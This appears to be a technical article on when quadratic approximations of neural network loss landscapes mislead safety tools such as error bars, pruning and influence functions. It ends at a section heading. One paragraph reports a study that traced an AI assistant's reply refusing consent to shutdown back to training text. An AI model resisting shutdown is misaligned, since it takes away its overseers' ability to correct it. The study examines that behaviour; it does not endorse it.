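# When quadratic approximations of the loss landscape mislead AI safety tools

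## What the quadratic picture assumes

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of the network's errors, is low. The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. Nobody can draw or store this function for a large network, so people who study trained networks usually replace it near the trained weights with a quadratic function, the many-dimensional version of a parabola. This is called the quadratic approximation.

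Engineers and safety researchers use the quadratic approximation to put error bars on predictions, choose which weights to remove when shrinking a network, trace an output back to training examples, predict what further training will damage, and argue that a network will behave well on new inputs. The formulas they use hold exactly when the loss is a quadratic bowl whose lowest point is at the trained weights. When the landscape has another shape, the formulas usually still return a number, but the number itself doesn't show that it is wrong.

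### The loss near the trained weights

For a function of one variable, school calculus gives the approximation L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + L′(w)d + ½L″(w)d². With many weights, w becomes a list of numbers and d a list of changes, one per weight. The slope L′ becomes the gradient g, the list of the loss's derivatives with respect to each weight. The second derivative L″ becomes the Hessian H, a square matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. The second-order Taylor expansion then reads

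L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd.

L(w) is the loss at the trained weights. The linear term gᵀd multiplies each change by the slope in that weight and adds up the results. The quadratic term ½dᵀHd is half the sum of every product of two changes, weighted by the matching entry of H, and accounts for how the slope changes along the step. The expansion leaves out all terms of third order and higher.

The quadratic term is easier to read when a step is split along the Hessian's eigenvectors, which are perpendicular directions that each contribute to the term separately. The curvature along an eigenvector is its eigenvalue λ, and a step of length c in that direction adds ½λc² to the estimated loss. The loss curves upward along the eigenvector if λ is positive and downward if λ is negative. If λ is at or near zero, the direction is called flat.

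At a stationary point, the gradient is zero, so the linear term drops out and the estimated change in loss is ½dᵀHd. In *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX*, which describes a software package for error bars, Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) explicitly drop this term "due to the assumed local optimality" of the trained weights.

### A network with two weights

Even a network with two weights shows most of the difficulties. It multiplies its input x by a and then by b, so f(x) = abx, and it is trained to output 1 at x = 1. The loss is ½(ab − 1)². Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022) work through the same example in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*.

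The gradient has entries (ab − 1)b and (ab − 1)a. Both are zero wherever ab = 1, which is a whole curve of perfect solutions, including a = b = 1, a = 2 with b = ½, and a = 10 with b = 0.1. The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 off the diagonal, so at a = b = 1 all four entries equal 1. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives (2, 2), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0, 0), so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.

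The zero appears because a can rise while b falls and the product stays the same. If a moves to 1 + t and b to 1 − t, the product is 1 − t² and the loss is ½t⁴, which has no quadratic term. If b = 1/a, the loss does not change at all. A minimum whose Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue is called a degenerate minimum.

Elsewhere on the curve, one eigenvalue is still 0 and the other is a² + b². (Zhao and colleagues give twice that value, but the eigenvalues must sum to the trace of their Hessian, which is a² + b².) The curvature is therefore 100.01 at a = 10 and b = 0.1, and 2 at a = b = 1, although the network computes the same function at both points.

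Larger networks have flat directions for the same reason. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) gives the general argument. If a continuous family of weight changes leaves the loss unchanged, it moves a stationary point only to other stationary points. The gradient therefore stays zero along the family, and the Hessian, which measures how the gradient changes, has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Each independent symmetry contributes at least one zero eigenvalue, as *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) also shows. Networks of ReLU units, which pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, have such a symmetry at every hidden unit, because multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the network's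 output.

### Four assumptions

The tools in this field share four assumptions, though not every tool needs all of them:

1. The gradient is zero at the trained weights.
2. The curvature matrix can be inverted.
3. The tool's step stays where the higher-order terms are small.
4. The matrix that the software computes resembles the true Hessian.

A leftover gradient matters most where the landscape is flat. Along a direction with slope s and curvature λ, the linear term is larger than the quadratic one for every step shorter than 2s/λ, and this distance grows without limit as λ approaches zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) noted that gradients at the end of training were small but not zero. Even a zero gradient does not prove that training reached a minimum. In the two-weight network, the gradient also vanishes at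 a = b = 0, but the Hessian's eigenvalues there are 1 and −1, and the loss falls when both weights increase together.

A tool has to invert H whenever it works out how the minimum would move. Adding a small extra term with slope p to the loss moves the quadratic model's minimum by d, where Hd + p = 0, so d = −H⁻¹p. If the extra term penalises only the weight a, with slope ε, then at a = b = 1 the changes in a and b must add up to both −ε and 0. No solution exists, because the quadratic model is flat along the valley and so doesn't limit how far the weights slide along it.

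The small network also shows the limit on step size. If both weights grow from 1 to 1.1, the expansion predicts a loss of 0.020 and the true loss is 0.022. If a compression method sets both weights to zero, the predicted loss is 2 and the true loss is 0.5. At a = b = −1, the predicted loss is 8, but the true loss is zero because (−1)(−1) = 1. Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) reported in *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* that, for real networks, the approximation usually holds only very close to the minimum.

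### Matrices that stand in for the Hessian

The fourth assumption is needed because almost nobody inverts the true Hessian of a large network, which has D² entries for D weights. Kühn and Rosenow's image classifier has 410,880 weights, which is tiny by present standards, but its Hessian has about 170 billion entries, and they computed only the leading 5,000 eigenvectors. The true Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues, which cannot be interpreted as inverse variances, for example.

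The Gauss-Newton matrix removes the negative eigenvalues. For one training example, write the loss as ℓ(f(w)), where f is the network's output. Differentiating twice by the chain rule gives two pieces:

H = ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f.

The first piece contains the curvature of the loss with respect to the output and only first derivatives of the network. The second contains the network's second derivatives. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the first piece, averaged over the examples. For the usual losses ℓ″ is never negative, so neither are the matrix's eigenvalues. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) points out that the matrix equals the Hessian when the model fits the data perfectly, because ℓ′ is then zero on every example. A zero gradient is a weaker condition, because the average over examples can be zero when the individual terms are not, as Sagun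 and colleagues observe.

In the two-weight network, the Gauss-Newton matrix has b² and a² on the diagonal and ab off it. At a = b = 1 it equals the Hessian. At a = b = ½, partway through training, its eigenvalues are ½ and 0, while the Hessian's are −¼ and ¾. The Gauss-Newton matrix has zero curvature along (1, −1), the direction in which the Hessian's curvature is largest. Kühn and Rosenow prove that, in general, a symmetry that leaves the network's outputs unchanged gives the Gauss-Newton matrix a zero eigenvalue at any weights, but guarantees one for the Hessian only at stationary points. A zero eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix therefore doesn't show that training has finished.

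The Fisher matrix is defined through probability, but it equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error and for the cross-entropy loss of classifiers. The definition treats the network's output as a probability distribution over labels and uses the gradient of the log-likelihood of a label drawn from that distribution. The Fisher matrix is the average of this gradient's outer product with itself, over inputs and drawn labels. Its quadratic form ½dᵀFd approximates how far the network's predicted distribution moves when the weights change by d, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Fisher and Gauss-Newton matrices are equal for these two losses because ℓ″ does not depend on the label. The Fisher matrix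 is attractive in practice because software can estimate it from gradients alone.

Some software uses the labels in the training data instead of drawing labels from the model. This gives the empirical Fisher matrix, which is not the same as the Fisher matrix. At a = b = 1, the two-weight network fits its one example perfectly, so the gradient on the true label is zero and every entry of the empirical Fisher matrix is zero, while all four entries of the Fisher matrix are 1.

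The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, but it is still too large to store, so K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates it. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* to speed up training. In its common form, K-FAC ignores all curvature between layers and keeps one block of the matrix per layer. It then approximates each block as the Kronecker product of two small matrices, one built from the signals entering the layer and the other from the gradients at its output. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has a trillion entries, while the two factors together have two million. Inverting the factors separately is enough to invert the whole approximated block. The factorization assumes that the signals and gradients vary independently of each other.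 Martens and Grosse call this "a major approximation" that is unlikely to become exact under realistic conditions, though they found it fairly accurate in their experiments. EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's eigenvalues by measuring the curvature along each eigenvector directly, but it leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

In the two-weight network, splitting by layer hides the flat direction. Each weight is its own layer, so K-FAC keeps only the diagonal entries, b² and a². At a = b = 1, both eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are 1, so it is invertible and has no flat direction.

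*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such losses matter for influence functions, which trace a model's outputs to training examples. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 8-by-8 images of handwritten digits and replaced the Hessian in stages, first with the Gauss-Newton matrix, then with its layer blocks, then with EK-FAC and finally with K-FAC. Matrices closer to the Hessian generally gave scores that agreed better with actual retraining. In the eight-layer network, the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC made up 41 to 60 per cent of the total error in the matrix, depending on the length of training. But the size of a matrix error poorly predicted how much accuracy the scores lost. After only 10 passes through the data, the switch from Hessian to Gauss-Newton accounted for 3.5 per cent of the matrix error and about 72 per cent of the lost accuracy.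 After 1,000 passes, its share of the lost accuracy was about 5 per cent. These are very small networks, and Hong and colleagues caution that the ordering may not carry over to larger ones. Still, the result ties the fourth assumption to the first, because the Gauss-Newton matrix was a safer substitute late in training than early on.

### Damping

Damping adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of the curvature matrix. If the matrix has no negative eigenvalues, any λ above zero makes it invertible. Damping also shortens the step, making it more likely to stay where the quadratic model is reasonable. *A Kronecker-factored approximate Fisher matrix for convolution layers* (2016) notes that damping is equivalent to confining the step to a ball around the current weights. Martens and Grosse describe damping as "non-optional" for this family of methods, because it has to make up for errors in both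 the quadratic model and the approximate matrix.

In a flat direction, though, the damping constant can determine the whole prediction. The earlier penalty on a, with slope ε, had no solution at a = b = 1. The damped formula predicts that a falls by about 50ε with λ = 0.01 and by about 500ε with λ = 0.001. Hong and colleagues instead used the pseudo-inverse, which discards directions of near-zero curvature and predicts a fall of 0.25ε for the same network.

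Damping has little effect on the answer unless the push has a component along the flat directions, when it largely determines the answer. In the two-weight network, the gradient of any training example is a multiple of (b, a). At a = b = 1 this points straight across the valley, a direction in which the curvature is 2. Damping of 0.01 raises that curvature to 2.01 and changes the answer by half a per cent.

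For error bars, a prior belief about the size of the weights has the same effect as damping, because the software adds the prior's precision as a constant to every eigenvalue. Weber and colleagues consider it an advantage that the Gauss-Newton matrix with such a prior gives a valid distribution at any weights, since exact minima are hard to reach in deep learning. A valid distribution is therefore not evidence that training reached a minimum.

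### What the tools take from the expansion

The tools often share curvature approximations as well as assumptions. Dangel and colleagues list error bars, influence functions, pruning and model merging among the uses of K-FAC, so a flaw in one curvature matrix can affect several kinds of safety evidence. Below is what each tool takes from the expansion and what may depend on it.

- Laplace error bars take the inverse of the curvature matrix as the spread of plausible weights, and an operator may let a system act without human review wherever the bars are narrow.
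- Second-order pruning takes ½dᵀHd as the cost of deleting or rounding weights, and a developer may release the compressed model on the assumption that its refusals of harmful requests survived.
- Influence functions take the inverse Hessian times an example's gradient as the effect of that example on the weights, and investigators may rely on the resulting ranking to decide which data taught a model a dangerous behaviour.
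- Fine-tuning safeguards take the directions of high curvature as the ones that further training must not disturb, and a company may open a model to customers' own training data because the predicted damage is small.
- Basin arguments take small eigenvalues as the mark of a wide basin and infer from the width that the network will generalise, an inference that someone may offer as a reason to trust a model outside its tests.

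Such a calculation can bear directly on a safety question, as influence functions show. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), from the AI developer Anthropic, used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights. One test case was an AI assistant's reply that it did not consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the highest-ranked training passages merely shared words with the reply. For the largest model, they shared its theme, and the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The difference matters because forecasts of a model's abilities and the choice of remedy both depend on whether the model splices together stored text or generalises from it. Grosse and colleagues also warned that influence functions for neural networks had poorly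 matched the results of retraining, which they were meant to predict.

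## Checking whether training stopped at a minimum

The assumption that the gradient is zero often fails for large networks, and anyone with the trained weights and the training data can test it. They can measure the gradient over the full training set, calculate how far the quadratic model's stationary point is from the trained weights, and then train a little further to see whether the loss falls.

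### The gradient, the Newton step and further training

Training software usually logs the gradient norm, the length of the gradient, for one small random batch of examples. On average, the squared norm from m randomly drawn examples exceeds the true squared norm by σ²/m, where σ² measures how much the gradients of single examples vary. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, measured this error for ResNet-101, an image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their estimate fell from 2.68 with a few hundred images to 0.70 with about 160,000, and the last few doublings of the sample barely changed it. Most of the first figure was sampling noise, but the remaining 0.70 was a real gradient. The check must also use the gradient of the same loss that the tool approximates. If training included weight decay,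 a penalty on the squared size of the weights, the check has to include the penalty's gradient.

Whether a gradient norm of 0.70 is large depends on the curvature. The quadratic model has a stationary point at the Newton step, the change d that solves g + Hd = 0. Along an eigenvector with slope s and positive curvature λ, the step has length s/λ and the predicted drop in loss is s²/(2λ).

Suppose the gradient is 0.1 along a direction of curvature 0.001. The predicted minimum is 0.1/0.001 = 100 units away. Over that distance, the linear term lowers the loss by 10 and the quadratic term raises it by 5, so the predicted drop is 5. A tool that leaves out the linear term predicts a rise of 5 for the same move. If the current loss is 3, the full expansion also fails, because it predicts a loss of −2 and the usual losses cannot be negative. The same gradient along a direction of curvature 10 would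 be harmless, because the minimum would be 0.01 units away and the predicted drop would be 0.0005. Damping can hide the problem, since adding 0.01 to the curvature shortens the 100-unit step to about 9 units.

Further training tests the prediction directly, but a flat loss curve at an unchanged step size is weak evidence of a minimum. The step size, or learning rate, multiplies the gradient in each update. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-101 at a constant step size of 0.01 for 300 passes through the data. They saw no clear progress after about 50 passes, yet the gradient norm stayed well above zero. Under the standard schedule, which cuts the step size tenfold every 30 passes, the loss levelled off and then fell again after a cut. A continuation run should therefore use a smaller step size than the original run ended with.

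A version that needs less compute suits models that are too large to keep training. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, search for the smallest step along the optimiser's update direction that raises the loss. They double or halve a trial step until the loss crosses its starting value and then narrow the interval, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. They designed the search to measure curvature, but any trial step that lowers the full training loss also shows that the weights are not at a minimum. Finding no such step is much weaker evidence that they are at one, because the search covers only one direction.

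### Early stopping and mini-batch noise

The simplest reason for a leftover gradient is that developers stop training early. Antorán, Janz and colleagues remark in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) that training to convergence is "almost never done". Developers often stop instead when performance on held-out data no longer improves.

Longer training would not remove the noise from mini-batches, the small random samples used to compute the gradient at each step. Even where the full gradient is zero, the gradient of a batch usually is not, so the next update moves the weights away. If a single weight x has loss ½λx² and each batch adds a random error of variance σ² to the gradient, an update with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ and adds a random shift of variance η²σ². The variance of x settles at ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ)), where the shrinkage balances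 the noise.

With η = 0.1 and σ = 1, a weight with curvature 1 ends up fluctuating around its minimum at a typical distance of about 0.23 units. For a weight with curvature 0.001, that distance is about 7 units. Both raise the loss by nearly the same amount on average, about 0.025, so the loss curve doesn't show that the second weight is roughly thirty times farther from its minimum.

### Step sizes and the limit on curvature

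Gradient descent can miss the minimum even without any noise. On the loss ½λx², one step gives

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

The weight x approaches zero only if 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, which for positive curvature means λ < 2/η. With a step size of 0.01, the limit is 200. At curvature 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5 and the oscillations shrink toward zero, while at curvature 250, each step multiplies x by −1.5 and they grow without bound. With many weights, the same rule applies along each eigenvector, so the quadratic model is stable only if the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is below 2/η.

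Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that sharpness can rise to the limit during training and stay near it. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes every update from all the training examples, so sampling noise played no part. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify 5,000 images with a step size of 0.01. Its sharpness rose steadily to the limit of 200. The weights then began to swing along the sharpest direction, as the quadratic model predicts, and after about 215 further steps the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above the limit, and the loss went up and down over short stretches while falling over long ones. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability and found it across many architectures, including a small language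 model.

The step size limited the sharpness. When the researchers cut it from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only near the new limit of 300. Taking steps small enough to avoid the limit is impractical. For one standard image classifier, the sharpness would have risen from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if nothing had restrained it. Staying below the limit throughout would have taken at least 16,622 steps, whereas training with a step size of 0.16 took 329. In mini-batch training, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, but larger steps and smaller batches still lead to flatter regions.

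The quadratic model cannot explain why training survives, since it predicts divergence. The two-weight network f(x) = abx shows what the model leaves out. Write r = ab − 1 for the error. One step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²).

As long as the swings stay moderate, each one brings a² and b² closer together. The curvature across the valley of solutions is a² + b², which is smallest when the two are equal, so the swings push the weights towards flatter solutions.

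With η = 0.2, the limit 2/η is 10, but the solution a = 4, b = 0.25 has curvature 16. Starting from a = 4, b = 0.26, the error changes sign and more than doubles at each of the first few steps. The loss climbs from 0.0008 to about 17 at the seventh step, and the weights then settle at a solution with curvature of about 2.4. Real networks usually end much closer to the limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) noted in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* that two-layer networks and similar simple models often overshoot in this way, and they constructed another small function whose final sharpness lies just below 2/η.

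### Central flows

For networks in general, the missing ingredient is the third-order term of the Taylor expansion. Let the weights swing by an amount x along the sharpest direction u, around an average position w, and let S be the sharpness there. The gradient at the displaced weights is approximately

∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S.

The middle term changes sign with each swing and cancels over time. The last term contains x², so it does not cancel, and following it downhill lowers the sharpness. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) averages out the swings to get a smooth path, the central flow. It sets the strength of the sharpness term to the one value that keeps S from rising above 2/η. For several architectures, the resulting equation closely matched the long-run path of the weights and the size of the swings.

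The loss falls steadily along this averaged path, which runs near the floor of a valley. The actual weights bounce between the valley's walls, where the loss and the gradient norm are both higher. The gradient norm alone therefore doesn't show how far the weights are from the predicted minimum. If the weights are displaced from the floor by x along a direction of curvature 2/η, the slope is 2x/η, which may be large, but the Newton step along that direction has length x and only returns them to the floor. Along a nearly flat direction, a much smaller slope can put the predicted minimum far away.

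The derivation of central flows is informal and covers only full-batch training. Their predictions also get worse at large step sizes and after large spikes in the loss. *Rod Flow* (2026) offers a different smooth model that tracks gradient descent closely on a test loss with two weights, and *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the value 2/η by adding up the changes in loss along the path.

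### Normalisation layers with weight decay

Some networks have no minimum. A normalisation layer rescales the signals passing through it to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights that feed it by the same positive number leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Most modern networks contain such layers, and developers commonly train them with weight decay.

Antorán and colleagues prove in a few lines that this combination rules out a local minimum:

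1. Call the weights that feed the normalisation layer v, and replace them with kv. The outputs do not change, so neither does the part of the loss that depends on the data.
2. The weight-decay penalty on v is proportional to k², so any k slightly below 1 lowers the total loss.
3. This holds at every setting of the weights, and k can always be reduced further without reaching zero. There are always weights nearby with a lower loss.

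The gradient check therefore cannot return exactly zero. If the penalty is ½γ‖v‖², the slope of the total loss along v is γ‖v‖, and the gradient norm is at least that large. The Newton step is even more misleading. Where the data part of the loss has zero gradient, the step for these weights is exactly −v, so the quadratic model places its minimum at v = 0, where the layer would have to divide by zero. (Software adds a small constant to the divisor to prevent this, so the symmetry breaks down for very small weights.) For Laplace error bars, Antorán and colleagues propose expanding the loss of a linearised network around that network's own minimum to fix the problem.

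The same symmetry makes raw gradient norms hard to compare. Multiplying v by 10 leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, but it divides the gradient of the data loss by 10 and the curvature by 100. The Newton step therefore becomes ten times longer. The predicted drop in the data loss, s²/(2λ), stays the same, so it is the safest of these numbers to compare between networks.

### Weights that keep moving

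These causes suggest that the weights should keep moving after the loss levels off, and researchers have measured such motion. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five image classifiers that others had trained on ImageNet and trained them for 10 more passes through the data. Performance had converged, but the weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed. Their squared distance from the starting point grew as a power of the number of steps, with no sign of levelling off. This also happened in networks without normalisation layers.

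Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient instead of the distance. On ImageNet, the loss settled within each period of constant step size, while the gradient norm stayed roughly the same. Smaller constant step sizes gave larger gradient norms, the opposite of what we would expect if only large steps kept training from reaching a minimum. Transformer-XL, a language model of that period, behaved the same way.

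The exception was CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection, where the network fitted its training data almost perfectly and the gradient norm did go to zero. When the loss on every example is near zero, each example's gradient also vanishes, and so does the noise between batches. A tool's success on a small network that has memorised its training set is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a large network that has not.

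The loss can settle while the gradient is still nonzero because two effects of each update cancel. On average, an update lowers the loss by about the step size η times the squared gradient norm. It also raises the loss by an amount that depends on the curvature and on η² times the squared size of the noisy gradient. Reducing η shrinks the increase more than the decrease, so the loss starts to fall again. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this, showing that if the long-run distribution of the weights does not consist of stationary points, a sufficiently small step size lowers the expected loss at the next step.

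### Language models and learning-rate decay

Developers of language models usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, a practice known as learning-rate decay. If the learning rate reaches zero, the weights stop changing whether or not they are at a minimum.

In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) showed that the gradient norm of a language model with 120 million weights more than doubled towards the end of its run. He traced the rise to the combined effect of weight decay, normalisation layers and the learning-rate schedule. According to the theory summarised in *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), the ratio of the gradient norm to the weight norm in a normalised layer tends towards √(2λ/γ), where λ is here the weight-decay coefficient and γ is the learning rate. If the learning rate falls to a quarter of its value, the ratio doubles. Defazio's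 remedy is to lower the weight decay in step with the learning rate. A rising gradient norm in such a run does not necessarily mean that training has gone wrong, but it does mean that the gradient is not approaching zero.

Decay also lets the curvature grow, as cutting the step size did in the 2021 experiment. Kalra and colleagues applied their search to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an openly released language model with 7 billion weights. Their measure of sharpness fell early in training, then rose through the rest of pre-training and the shorter stage after it, while the learning rate declined. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found a similar rise in five language models. As a stand-in for sharpness, it used how much a model's predictions changed when its weights were changed at random. Developers control when the learning rate decays, which supports reading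 the decay as a cause of the rise.

The limit 2/η does not apply directly to these models, because most of them are trained with Adam, an optimiser that scales the step separately for each weight and averages recent gradients. Kalra and colleagues derive a limit of (2/η − γ)(1 + β)/(1 − β) for the Hessian rescaled in the same way, where γ is the strength of weight decay and β controls the averaging. With the common setting β = 0.9, (1 + β)/(1 − β) is 19.

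*Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey so far, covering more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, the researchers froze the quadratic approximation, added just enough curvature to cancel any negative eigenvalues, and simulated further training on the result at a range of learning rates. At many checkpoints, the simulation stayed stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at a slightly higher one, so training there was at the edge of stability.

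Training did not stay at the edge of stability in every run. With small batches, the simulation stayed bounded after the early phase of training, even at the higher learning rates tested. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, the edge of stability disappeared for the rest of the run, but after a smaller cut it could return as the curvature rose. Learning-rate decay can therefore remove the large swings and make the positively curved part of the quadratic model usable again. But Cai and colleagues found negative curvature throughout pre-training, even after decay, so decay does not bring training to a minimum.

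Some developers may now deliberately decay the learning rate less. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that larger learning rates and shorter decay periods leave models that forget less during fine-tuning, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for dropping the decay altogether. The weights of such models would probably still be swinging more widely when training stops, so it helps to know the final learning rate before applying any of these tools.

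### What still holds without convergence

If the gradient is not zero when training stops, Laplace error bars are centred in the wrong place. Influence functions also wrongly assume that training reached a minimum, which makes their estimates differ from the results of retraining.

The expansion remains valid for small steps if it includes the gradient term. Analyses of the model's outputs that do not involve the training loss also remain valid. The Fisher matrix measures the shift in predictions, which is zero at the current weights and never negative, so it has no linear term, whether or not training has finished.

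Averages over time are also more dependable than single sets of weights. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with gradient descent on the function 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, which is guaranteed to reach a stationary point if the step size is below 0.02. At 0.04, the weights end up cycling among a few points forever. The loss keeps jumping from step to step, but its running average converges, and so does the share of time spent at each point. For neural networks trained with weight decay, they prove under mild conditions that the average change in loss per update shrinks to zero as training goes on. The theorem does not establish how low the loss is or guarantee that the distribution of the weights converges to a single limit. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) makes the related point that some statistics of the learned function can settle into a fixed distribution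 while the weights do not.

Individual answers may be less stable than averages. In the central-flow experiments, a network's prediction on a single example moved erratically from step to step, although the averaged path changed smoothly. Zhang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which image classifiers' overall accuracy was fairly stable while their predictions on particular images varied widely. So even when a model's average score on a safety test is steady, its response to a particular prompt could have been different if training had stopped a few steps earlier.

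## Measuring curvature and sorting the flat directions

The Newton step depends on the curvature, but the Hessian H of a model with a billion weights has 10¹⁸ entries, so software computes only the product Hv for a chosen direction v. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along v. If v is an eigenvector, Hv is v multiplied by the curvature along v.

### Hessian-vector products

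Software can compute the product by differentiating twice. It computes the gradient g, multiplies it entry by entry with v, adds up the results and differentiates the sum, because ∇(gᵀv) = Hv. According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), this takes two passes of backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) and about as much memory as a single gradient. For an image classifier with 23 million weights, one product over 128 images took about 5 seconds on an Apple processor.

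Developers split large language models across many processors, and the standard routines for differentiating twice then have to gather all the weights in one place. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid this by computing the ordinary gradient at two nearby points:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w − εv)] / 2ε.

Here v has length 1 and ε is the finite-difference step. If ε is too large, the formula gives an average of the curvature over the whole segment instead of the curvature at the trained weights. In the two-weight network f(x) = abx at a = b = 1, the curvature along the flat direction (1, −1) is zero, but the formula gives ε²/2, which is 0.005 for a step of 0.1 and 0.5 for a step of 1.

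If ε is too small, the two gradients are nearly equal, so their difference is mostly rounding error, and dividing by ε magnifies that error. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so for a gradient of length 1, a step of 10⁻⁵ produces an error of about 0.01 in Hv. This is larger than most eigenvalues of a typical network's Hessian. The rounding error is proportional to the length of the gradient, so measurements are noisier when training stopped far from a stationary point.

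Granziol and Juarev derive the step that balances the two errors, which is proportional to the cube root of the rounding precision. They put this step at 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.1 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training. Their experiments only partly agree with the derived values. On Pythia-160M, an openly released language model with 160 million weights, a few large eigenvalues stood out for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. The spectrum looked like that of a random matrix at 10⁻⁵ and also at 10⁻², which is within the derived range. It is therefore safer to repeat the measurement at several steps and look for a range in which the answer stays the same.

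The Gauss-Newton matrix also allows such products. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) finds them in two stages, first computing how the outputs change along v and then mapping that change back to the weights. Because this matrix has no negative eigenvalues, its flat directions are at the bottom of the spectrum. In the Hessian, they lie between the negative and positive eigenvalues and are harder to isolate.

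### The Lanczos method

The Lanczos method estimates the eigenvalues of a huge matrix from a modest number of such products. It replaces H with a small matrix T, as follows:

1. Draw a random direction q₁ of length 1.
2. Compute Hq₁. Its component along q₁ is the first diagonal entry of T.
3. Subtract that component. The length of what remains is the entry beside the diagonal, and its direction is q₂.
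4. Multiply q₂ by H, subtract the components along q₁ and q₂, and continue in the same way for m steps.
5. Compute the eigenvalues of T, an m-by-m matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and next to it. They approximate eigenvalues of H.
6. Take the first entry of each eigenvector of T and square it. The result estimates what share of H's eigenvalues lie near that value.

The last step works because a random direction has, on average, the same squared component along every eigenvector of H.

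In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, all four entries of H are 1. Multiplying the starting direction (1, 0) by H gives (1, 1), so the first diagonal entry of T and the entry beside it are both 1, and the next direction is (0, 1). After two steps, T equals H and has the correct eigenvalues, 2 and 0, with the correct share of one half each. After one step, T is the single number 1, which is the average of those eigenvalues but not an eigenvalue of H. When m is much smaller than the number of weights, most of the values Lanczos returns are averages like this, each representing a large group of eigenvalues.

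Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, checked the method on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough for them to compute every eigenvalue exactly. With 90 steps and 10 random starting directions, the estimated distribution, slightly smoothed, was almost identical to the exact one. The running time grows quickly with network size. For an 18-layer image classifier on the ImageNet photographs, running the method from one starting direction took about half as long as training the model.

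Lanczos finds the largest positive and negative eigenvalues first and those near zero last. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that m steps resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest. By this rule, ten steps reach about one hundredth of the largest eigenvalue, and the paper's 1,200 steps on a language model with 150 million weights reach about one millionth. The resolution is worse for the Hessian than for the Gauss-Newton matrix because some steps go to finding the negative end of the spectrum.

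Rounding errors also make the method less accurate over long runs. The directions q₁, q₂ and so on should be perpendicular, but small errors tilt new directions back towards earlier ones, and false copies of large eigenvalues appear. Storing every direction and, at each step, subtracting the new direction's components along all the earlier ones corrects this. Meterez and colleagues found that without this correction, accuracy fell after about 100 steps. They needed about 750 gigabytes to store the directions for one saved model.

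### A few large eigenvalues and a long tail

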